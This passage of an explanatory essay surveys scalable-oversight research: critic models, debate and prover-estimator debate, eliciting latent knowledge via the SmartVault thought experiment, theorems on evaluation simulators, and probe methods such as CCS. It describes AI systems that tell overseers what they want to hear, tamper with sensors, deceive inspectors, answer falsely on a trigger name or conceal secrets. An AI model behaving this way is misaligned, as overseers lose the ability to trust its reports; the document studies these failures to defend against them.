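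Formal proofs are getting easier to produce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution. This is one case, from the company's own account, in a field where people had already agreed on how to state the theorem.

### Critics

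Many of a firm's requirements for a patch are hard to state formally. For those requirements, a developer can train a critic, a model rewarded for pointing out faults that a person then confirms. The person has to judge whether each alleged fault is real, which takes more skill than running a proof checker.

The reward has to take account of invented faults as well as real ones. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for each fault that the engineer confirms and loses *c* points for each one that the engineer refutes. If the critic gives a suspected fault a probability *p* of being real, a report earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Reporting pays only if

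*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 0, the critic does best by reporting everything it can think of. With *c* = 1, it should report only suspicions that are more likely right than wrong, and with *c* = 4, only those with more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

Even an unreliable critic can save engineers' time. If 1 percent of patches have the token bug and a ninety-minute review catches it four times in five, the firm spends about 188 hours on review for each bug it finds. Suppose a critic reads every patch instead, only one in twenty of its reports is right, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each report. The firm then spends 3 hours and 20 minutes of engineers' time per bug found. This saving depends on reports that give the engineer something specific to test, such as sending two requests at once. If the critic reports only that the session handling is fragile, the engineer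 still has to do the ninety-minute review.

In an early experiment that Leike describes, people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques written by a model. The critiques helped them find more flaws in summaries written by models, by people, and by people who had deliberately added a subtle flaw. Leike said the effect was still fairly subtle. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

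In OpenAI's 2026 audit of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, 30 percent of the tasks that the automated filter flagged were false alarms by the researcher's count and 13 percent by the engineers'. Following up a flag was usually worth the effort by either count. These figures don't show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the 445 it didn't flag.

To measure what critics miss, Leike recommends a randomised trial with planted flaws. Researchers plant flaws in some of a model's real answers, then show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. Some evaluators have an AI assistant and some don't, and the researchers compare how many planted flaws each group finds. Leike suggests having models plant the flaws, or discarding any that people find easily, because a flaw that everyone notices makes a poor test. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to recognise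 tampering instead of faults. Leike agreed that planted flaws should resemble natural ones and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice.

Adding more critics can also catch faults that one critic misses, but the benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. Ten critics that each miss half of all faults would together miss about one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but they may all miss the same half if they share the author's blind spots.

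A critic's report may itself need checking. To prove a bug, the critic may have to write a test so complicated that the engineer needs a second assistant to look for mistakes in it. Leike sorts such tasks into levels. People judge first-level tasks unaided, second-level tasks with an assistant trained only on the first level, third-level tasks with an assistant trained on the second, and so on. He considers the second level alone very useful. At higher levels, he thinks it is hard to know when to trust the assistant, because a model may be better than its overseers at recognising a task's level and may behave well only on tasks they can check.

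### Debate

Someone at Leike's talk mentioned that physicists often tell him things about quantum gravity that he doesn't really understand, and that he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a training method on this principle in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each commits to an answer.
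2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can support their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the more truthful and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training adjusts both.

Debate relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A judge who could not have answered the question alone may still be able to settle the last point the debaters dispute.

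*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, claiming that a library it calls doesn't behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the pull request.

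In the recursive form of debate, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the other chooses which of them to dispute. If each round halves an argument of 1,024 steps, the judge has to check only one step after ten rounds. An argument of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can use this method to reach correct verdicts on problems far too complex for it to solve directly. But they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the one who disputes the claim always knows which half contains the mistake.

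### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters do not always know where an argument goes wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces. Such arguments had already come up in debate experiments without anyone designing them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use her example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test, the Miller–Rabin test, shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. To argue that the number is prime, the dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would need to factor the number to know which one to dispute. It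 loses if it picks a range without a factor, and if it picks a range with one, its opponent divides that range into ten more.

Debate can fail when both debaters know that an argument has a flaw but neither can locate it. The judge can't distinguish this from a debate in which a sound argument has survived every challenge. Accepting all such arguments rewards obfuscation, but rejecting them all means rejecting every long argument that is correct.

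### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the sceptical debater has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into pieces. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each piece is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer fits Bob's estimate.
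2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for all the ways in which they could be true or false together.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim, for higher stakes each time, until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.
5. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has named its direction correctly, and loses if she has named the wrong one. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.

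Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can reject the argument as a whole by saying that one subclaim is certainly false, while giving each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice then picks a subclaim and insists that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, because she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is.

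The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum expected payoff against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is sufficiently stable. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob who uses only moderately more computation than she does can keep her average payoff close to what her share of correct answers entitles her to. A developer could therefore judge from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. The theorem doesn't show that training will find these strategies, and it assumes the person's final judgment is correct.

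An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. The majority disappears if one sixth of all the studies switch from favourable to unfavourable. If that sixth is chosen at random from the favourable studies, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of switching, but the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion is four times as likely to be wrong as each favourable study, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

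In a chain of reasoning that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails, ρ is 100. The protocol gives up its advantage on such arguments. Bob can defeat a correct one by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its steps, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety. They find it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise human judgments. A mathematical proof can also fail because of a single step, but its steps can be exact, and Lean can check them all.

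The guarantee also requires much more computation if Alice splits a claim into many subclaims at once. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. This is an upper bound, and a trained model might need much less, but only experiments can show that.

The main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The error had been observable before they found it, but only by people who could follow the proof.

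### Judges who know less than the debaters

Experiments have mostly tested simpler forms of debate, with language models as debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in the results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 percent with the debate and 48 percent without it.

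The marked quotations gave the judge evidence to rely on. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again helped when the judge could not see a text that the debaters had read. When the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters, the results were mixed. The models in both studies are now old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current systems. But a judge who lacks the skill to assess an argument is worse off than one who lacks a document, and a firm that relies on a much stronger agent will often lack that skill.

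### Which failures become observable

A critic may not think to try the one value among trillions for which the generator issues a token of all zeros. A formal proof that the generator never issues that token has to cover every value, so the attempt to write one will fail. Nobody has to suspect the fault in advance, as long as somebody has thought to state the requirement.

For the weak constants, the firm would want a proof that nobody can feasibly predict the next token. Mathematicians can't prove this for any ordinary generator without relying on unproven assumptions, because the proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. They can prove that certain generators are at least as hard to break as a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. If the firm accepted only those generators, it would be relying on the difficulty of a problem that many specialists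 have attacked without success, but it would also reject other generators that may be just as sound.

A critic could expose the weak constants directly if it knew the relation, as a copy of the agent would. It could earn its reward by predicting the next token in front of an engineer. With such a critic available, the failure would be one that nobody has observed yet, rather than one that no affordable check can observe. An opponent in a debate has the same incentive to expose it. All this assumes that training has taught the model to search its knowledge for such faults and disclose them. A critic that has been useful on token bugs may never have tried to do this, so if it reports no fault in a generator, that is only weak evidence that the generator is sound.

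Debate can handle faults that no single test would expose. Suppose a patch is safe only if another team's service never stores tokens, but an update last month made that service start storing them. The opponent can show the judge that the patch depends on the service, then point to the line in a settings file that shows the service now stores tokens. If an agent's case for its patch is too complicated for anyone to find the flaw, prover-estimator debate can still deny the agent the reward, and the firm then rejects the patch without learning what was wrong with it.

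All three methods work only if the claim can be broken into pieces the judge can verify. When the agent that settles disputes for the payments firm infers which party is lying, its opponent can challenge the inference, and both can quote transactions that the staff can look up. But if the staff can't tell what the transactions imply, the debate ends in a disagreement they can't settle. The same happens if an agent warns that a generator will probably be broken within a few years but can't point to an attack.

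## Why the second kind leads to eliciting latent knowledge

When the payments firm has no check that can tell weak constants from sound ones, it can still ask the agent that chose them. The agent represents the relation between the constants, so a truthful answer would resolve the question. But the agent could instead say whatever the firm's engineers already believe, and they would be just as satisfied. Christiano and colleagues examined this problem in their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using a thought experiment about a vault.

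### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to use against a skilled burglar. An AI operates it for them in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
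2. A second model, which has learned to imitate the owners' judgments of such videos, rates the predicted video.
3. A search procedure repeats this for many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best rating.

The owners never have to understand the actions, so the vault can use plans that no person would have thought of. However, a plan gets a good rating whenever the diamond appears to be on its pedestal, even if the plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or makes the camera replay old footage. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The AI may be able to stop him, but training that rewards good footage can teach it to help him instead.

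To predict the footage correctly after such a plan, the predictor has to account for the tampering. If it represented the camera as working normally, it would predict an empty pedestal. The system therefore already contains the information the owners need, although the predicted video doesn't reveal it. A truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for them to reject the plan, as Cotra stressed in a reply to a reader of ARC's announcement. The owners can understand that the diamond is gone even if the thief uses technology that nobody could explain to them in time.

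### Two reporters with the same score

To get such answers, developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on questions they can answer themselves. For instance, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and easily notice any tampering. They would then hope that the reporter still answers truthfully when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter may only have to put it into words.

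To show how the hope could fail, they model both the predictor and the people as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, together with the probabilities that connect them. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The owners' net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". Two very different reporters would then do well in training:

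- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the owners' variables. It finds the points that the diamond occupies, works out which of the owners' locations they belong to, and reports that location.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
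|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The thief tapes up a photo, and its edge is visible | Diamond gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief tampers with the camera flawlessly | Diamond safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Developers can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. Training only compares answers with labels, so it doesn't favor the translator over the human simulator. The reporters disagree about flawless tampering, but the developers would mislabel that case. If the owners end up with a human simulator, questioning it won't protect them, because it will give a reassuring report on any plan that would fool them.

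Labelling mistakes favour the simulator over the translator. If developers label 10,000 cases and mistake three well-made fakes for the real diamond, the translator's answers will differ from three labels, while the simulator's will match them all. Astral Codex Ten points out that even one wrong label is enough to make "say what the questioner believes" fit the data better than "tell the truth". With perfect labels, the two rules score the same, so nobody can tell from the score which one the model has learned.

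At the payments firm, the two reporters would agree about every token bug an engineer has confirmed. But if someone asked whether an outsider could predict the generator's next token, the translator would answer yes and the simulator would answer no.

### Better data and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world where that training produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker wins even if that world is unlikely. They choose this strict standard because a method that works only while people can keep up with AI systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong without estimating how often it would.

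Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more cameras, perhaps watching each other, and having people examine the footage more carefully, but they don't want to rely on this. A capable enough system could plan around the extra cameras too, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They could send a person to look, but in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered up to $50,000 for new ideas, adds that once tampering has happened, perhaps no further action would reveal it. The camera and the controls might be connected only to a convincing simulation, so an owner who ordered the door to open would see the simulated door open.

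Next, the builder lets a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows which trick they used, so they can correctly label cases that the observers get wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now loses points, while the translator doesn't. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks every trick a person could think of. That reporter matches all the operator's labels and fails only when an attack depends on something no person understands, like the attack on the camera's transistors.

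The builder can then give the operator AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods make these assistants completely honest, but assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned may still cost too much to train. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the budget allows, and every label would still look correct to everyone. ARC expects that people could understand the missing facts with enough time or help, so a check would exist but would not be affordable.

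The last proposal, imitative generalisation, is meant to avoid the work of explanation. A search procedure looks for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best, and people then adopt those changes. If it worked, they would have the predictor's knowledge and could label its cleverest plans. But the best picture for predicting videos may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was safe.

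Each of these steps except the last produces labels for cases that people used to get wrong, so each turns some unobservable failures into ones that could be observed but haven't been yet. A firm with real patches to review may need little more than this. But the dishonest reporter also improves at every step, because it can imitate a better-informed person. ARC suspects that better data alone won't solve the problem and that developers will have to "open up the black box", which means rewarding or penalising how the model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

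### When the model's concepts are not ours

The failure of imitative generalisation is an example of *ontology mismatch*, in which a model divides up the world differently from people. People might think in terms of solid objects while the model tracks atoms. A model might also forecast social trends decades ahead using principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs or wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch, where parts of the model's reasoning have no short description in human terms. They thought this might be true of the language models of 2021, but considered it equally possible that those models mostly used familiar concepts that researchers hadn't yet identified in them.

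People might still be able to overcome a mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world, along with a program that turns the code into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code themselves. But once they could watch it run, they might work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar things, and the right correspondence might then seem obvious. However, nobody has described how people would know they had found the right correspondence, for any model they might receive.

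To keep the problem manageable, Christiano and colleagues ask only for clear answers to questions that people already understand. Suppose a model represents a chair as a pattern of constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether it is the same chair as a minute ago. The model should answer yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, but not if someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one.

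Other questions are too vague to count. In one example, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "yes, there was miasma" may be the closest to correct, but if someone poisoned them, the answer should be no. Christiano and colleagues would not treat a wrong answer here as a compelling failure, because the idea of miasma is too imprecise. For the payments firm, "Can an outsider predict the next token?" is a suitable question, while "Is this a good design?" is much less so.

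Readers of ARC's announcement questioned whether the line is this clear. Charlie Steiner worried that what counts as the same diamond depends on the details of how people model the world, and that an AI under pressure to find good-looking plans would find cases where those details matter. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question can have an unambiguous answer if people can't settle it by observation. ARC replied that one can imagine a simple universe, know exactly which facts in it make people believe in diamonds, and see that those facts are absent in some situation, even though nobody inside could find out. This answers Kumar's doubt for simple universes but doesn't remove Steiner's worry about the real one.

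### Two ways to know more than the questioner

A model can know more than people because it has more evidence or because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a planet and a drone.

Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed a hypothesis until September 1846. Johann Galle then observed it through a telescope, one degree from the calculated position, and for that night he had evidence that other astronomers lacked.

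The drone navigates with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances by laser. It streams both feeds to a human operator, so the operator has all the sensor data that the drone has. But the operator can't interpret the LiDAR's point cloud, which the drone's AI can use to estimate the size, shape and distance of nearby objects.

A lack of evidence is, in principle, easy to fix by sharing the evidence. Other astronomers could look through a telescope too, and a reviewer who needs to see another team's settings file can ask for it. Sharing evidence doesn't help the drone's operator, who already has all of it. Nor does it help with the weak constants, which are already visible in the code. This may partly explain why debate helped judges who lacked a document more reliably than it helped judges who lacked the debaters' ability.

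### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer evaluates the labels. Let *x* be everything the agent observes when it answers, *Y* the true label, *E* the engineer's verdict and *D* the agent's answer. The agent earns a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

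An answer is *truthful* if it equals *Y*. It is *honest* if it is the label the agent considers most probable given *x*, even if that label is wrong. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of the conditions in question. An *evaluation simulator* answers with the evaluator's most probable verdict. This is a broader term for the human simulator, since the evaluator might be a machine.

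The first theorem applies when the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes*, which the agent can predict from what it observes. This means that for some question in training

arg max_y P(*E* = *y* | *x*) ≠ arg max_y P(*Y* = *y* | *x*)

where arg max_y stands for the value of *y* with the highest probability. **If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.**

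In the proof, an answer *a* earns an expected reward of P(*E* = *a* | *x*), so a robustly capable agent gives the answer on the left of the inequality. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, had already proved that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The agent therefore considers the answer on the right more probable than the one it gives, which makes it dishonest by definition.

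Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of the patches with a certain polished look are faulty, but the engineer approves 95 percent of them:

| Agent's answer | Chance that it is true | Chance that it earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 90% | 5% |
| "Sound" | 10% | 95% |

An agent that has learned both facts will answer "sound" because the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern. If the engineer instead got one verdict in ten wrong at random, the answer "faulty" would earn the reward 82 percent of the time, and honest answers would still earn more reward than dishonest ones.

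The second theorem allows the evaluator to be perfect in training. Let *S* be the set of conditions under which developers can train the agent. Suppose that the two sides of the inequality are equal under every condition in *S*, but differ under some condition σ outside *S*, such as code with faults too subtle for the engineer. **A training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on *S* may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.**

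To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals an agent might acquire, giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers under every condition in *S*. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore gets a perfect score in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. Under σ, that agent repeats the evaluator's mistake.

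### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch, so real systems may be harder to question than the theorems imply. The first theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except the agent's reward. This is reasonable for an agent that labels code, but less so for an AI that operates a vault, because it also changes the world it reports on.

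Robust capability is also a demanding condition, because real models do not earn the highest possible reward and may never learn a pattern in three wrong labels out of 10,000. Christiano and colleagues are therefore less worried about labelling mistakes than the first theorem might suggest. If training already favoured the translator, and 10,000 examples were enough to produce it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably do no harm. Developers could get closer to that rate by penalising only answers that a person confidently considers worse than an alternative, and by having an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken. Ordinary expert review is unlikely to come close to that rate, given how many errors experts missed in FrontierMath.

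The second theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If a strategy may produce any agent with a perfect training score, it may of course produce a bad one. Developers who can't rule out the simulator therefore can't be sure of honesty, but the theorem gives no probability that training will produce the simulator.

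The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback and behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But neural networks learn some solutions much more easily than others. If the translator were far easier to learn, ordinary training might produce it nearly every time, and developers with good evidence for this would no longer be indifferent in the theorem's sense. The second theorem makes precise Wentworth's objection that training can select for the right answers without selecting for the thinking that should produce them. It is compatible with Harms's reply that success on new and harder tests is evidence about that thinking, as long as somebody can mark the tests.

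Statisticians have solved a similar-looking problem by scoring forecasters so that reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. But this works only if the scorer knows what actually happened and the forecaster cares about the score. Friedl and colleagues point out that eliciting latent knowledge requires a model that stays honest when nobody will ever reward or penalise its answer.

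### Ways to make honesty the easier answer

Since both reporters can score perfectly, developers would need another way to make training favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties, the simplest of which is on complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, so the translator ought to be simpler.

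"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests this idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. A translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

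Another penalty applies to reporters that use late stages of the predictor's computation. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a painted screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips, a translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has represented it. A simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rest of the video, which determines whether people will discover the theft. The breaker replies with a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if he is certain to get away with it. After the tampering, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether he will take it. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" at that stage, whether or not he goes on to steal the diamond.

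Developers could also swap the predictor for one that works differently. Astral Codex Ten compares this to secretly giving a supposed Chinese translator a recording in Klingon. An honest translator couldn't translate it, while a fraud would continue as fluently as before. But a fraud who knew about the test could learn to recognise Chinese and talk nonsense whenever they heard anything else. A dishonest reporter could easily do the same if the original predictor had a short description.

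The most promising ideas make dishonesty harder to compute. Developers might compare the reporter's answers about many similar plans. If two plans are nearly identical and only one involves obvious tampering, a simulator will report tampering in one case and deny it in the other, which should look suspicious. A dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but this might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that, in the worst case, there is a way to cheat that takes little computation, though they call their argument for this far from watertight.

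Researchers could also try to read the answer directly from the predictor, without training a reporter, if some part of its network represented whether the diamond was there. They would have to make sure that this part didn't instead represent whether people will *think* the diamond is there, and practical tests of such methods have to deal with this confusion. The task becomes harder when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, because a complicated enough function can produce the expected answers whether or not the network represents the concept.

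In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case is possible, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open in June 2026 and offered no solution.

That doesn't mean it will cause trouble in practice. Christiano and colleagues identify two hopes that optimists seem to rely on. One is that reporters trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly, or that some other practical method will work. The other is that developers can get by with weaker systems, whose work people can still break down and judge, until those systems help solve the problem. This resembles Garriga-Alonso's plan of using each aligned model to help align the next. Both hopes are consistent with the theorems, but they depend on facts about real models that can't be proved mathematically.

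### What an honest answer is worth

Even a perfectly honest model can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he is wrong because of poor judgment rather than poor information.

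Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations leave no doubt about the answer. The first referee's observations leave room for doubt, and the second referee is not capable enough. Models that work on new problems will often fail to meet one of these two conditions.

This limits how much ELK could help the payments firm. If the agent doesn't know that its constants are weak, an honest answer would be "I know of no weakness", and a simulator would give the same answer. The same goes for any mistake the model has absorbed from the people who trained it.

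An honest reporter is thus a check like any other, and its sensitivity is the share of faults that the model knows about. Suppose that 10 percent of generators are weak, and that the model knows about the weakness in a share *w* of those cases. If an honest model reports no weakness, the chance that the generator is weak anyway is

0.1(1 − *w*) / [0.1(1 − *w*) + 0.9]

This is 1.1 percent if *w* is 0.9, 5.3 percent if *w* is 0.5, and the original 10 percent if *w* is 0. A solution to ELK would let the firm trust that the agent's answer reports what the agent knows. The firm would still need to estimate *w*, and it has no list of weak generators to base an estimate on.

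Honest reporting would also be useful for faults that people could have found themselves. If an agent knew about a token bug and admitted it, the firm would save many hours of review. But a developer who doubts the agent can still run the ninety-minute review. The case for ELK is strongest where no such review is available and the model has relevant knowledge.

The firm could avoid some of these cases by refusing work that its own engineers can't understand, as it does when it bans home-made generators. Christiano and colleagues consider the same option for the vault, which would mean rejecting plans that people can't follow. They worry that if such plans are very effective, strong incentives will lead somebody to use them despite the risk.

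## Testing methods that try to read out what a model knows

If firms will use work that their own people can't follow, it matters how well existing methods can reveal what a model knows. Researchers have tested such methods on real language models since 2022, but in every test they need to know the right answer to score a method.

### Hidden from the overseer but known to the experimenter

Experimenters hide the answer key from a simulated overseer, a person or program with limited knowledge. The method under test may use only what the overseer would have, such as hard questions without answers and perhaps some easier ones with answers. The experimenters then compare the method's results with the key.

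Suppose researchers want to test a method for the payments firm. They design a generator whose constants are related in a way they understand, teach a model the relation, and see whether an engineer who doesn't know it can get it out of the model. Like the firm, the engineer doesn't know the relation, but the researchers do. Because they could tell the engineer at any time, the weakness is a merely unobserved failure. A high score shows that the method works on relations that somebody knows, and expecting it to work on a relation that only the model knows is an extrapolation.

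An engineer can confirm any relation the method then extracts from the firm's own agent. But if the method reports no weakness, nobody can check whether that is correct, so the firm can't measure the method's sensitivity to faults that only the model knows about.

A test can also be too easy. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that a test model is informative only if it continues to know things its overseer doesn't and doesn't reveal them when asked. Many test models don't meet this standard. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to keep simple secrets, but they concede that a longer conversation might uncover them without any special method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*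 (2025) that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces inside it that simple tools can read. An implanted secret may therefore be easier to find than something a model learned in ordinary training.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which learned in training to conceal facts they had learned about politically sensitive topics, so the experimenters did not need to implant any secrets. Fairly simple techniques brought out many of the facts. However, the experimenters could still check the models' answers because the facts are public.

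### Probes and what else they can find

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If some set of weights makes this total high for statements the model represents as true and low for others, researchers can use the total to tell whether the model represents a statement as true without asking the model.

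In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which looks for such a probe without any labelled answers. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no. It then subtracts each group's average activation, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". If the probe gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, training minimises

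(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second term penalizes the probe for answering 0.5 to everything. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers report the more accurate of the two readings, which requires a little information from the correct answers.

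However, properties other than truth also fit the formula. Suppose the prompt describes a character, and the probe tracks whether that character would agree with each statement. The character agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, so the probe outputs 1 and 0, and both terms of the formula are zero. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and others showed that CCS can easily learn such features instead of truth. Whether a human evaluator would believe a statement also fits the formula, so a probe with a perfect training score may have found the human simulator's answer.

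Two other projects from 2023 tested whether a model's knowledge remains readable when its output, or the evidence available to people, is misleading. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer falsely whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on truthful contexts usually still indicated the correct answer in contexts where the model answered falsely. Fabien Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for measurement tampering that resemble the vault. Several measurements all indicate success, and the method has to determine whether the success is real or something interfered with the measurements. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were far from perfect. In both projects, the experimenters knew the truth beforehand.

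### Learning from a weak teacher or from none

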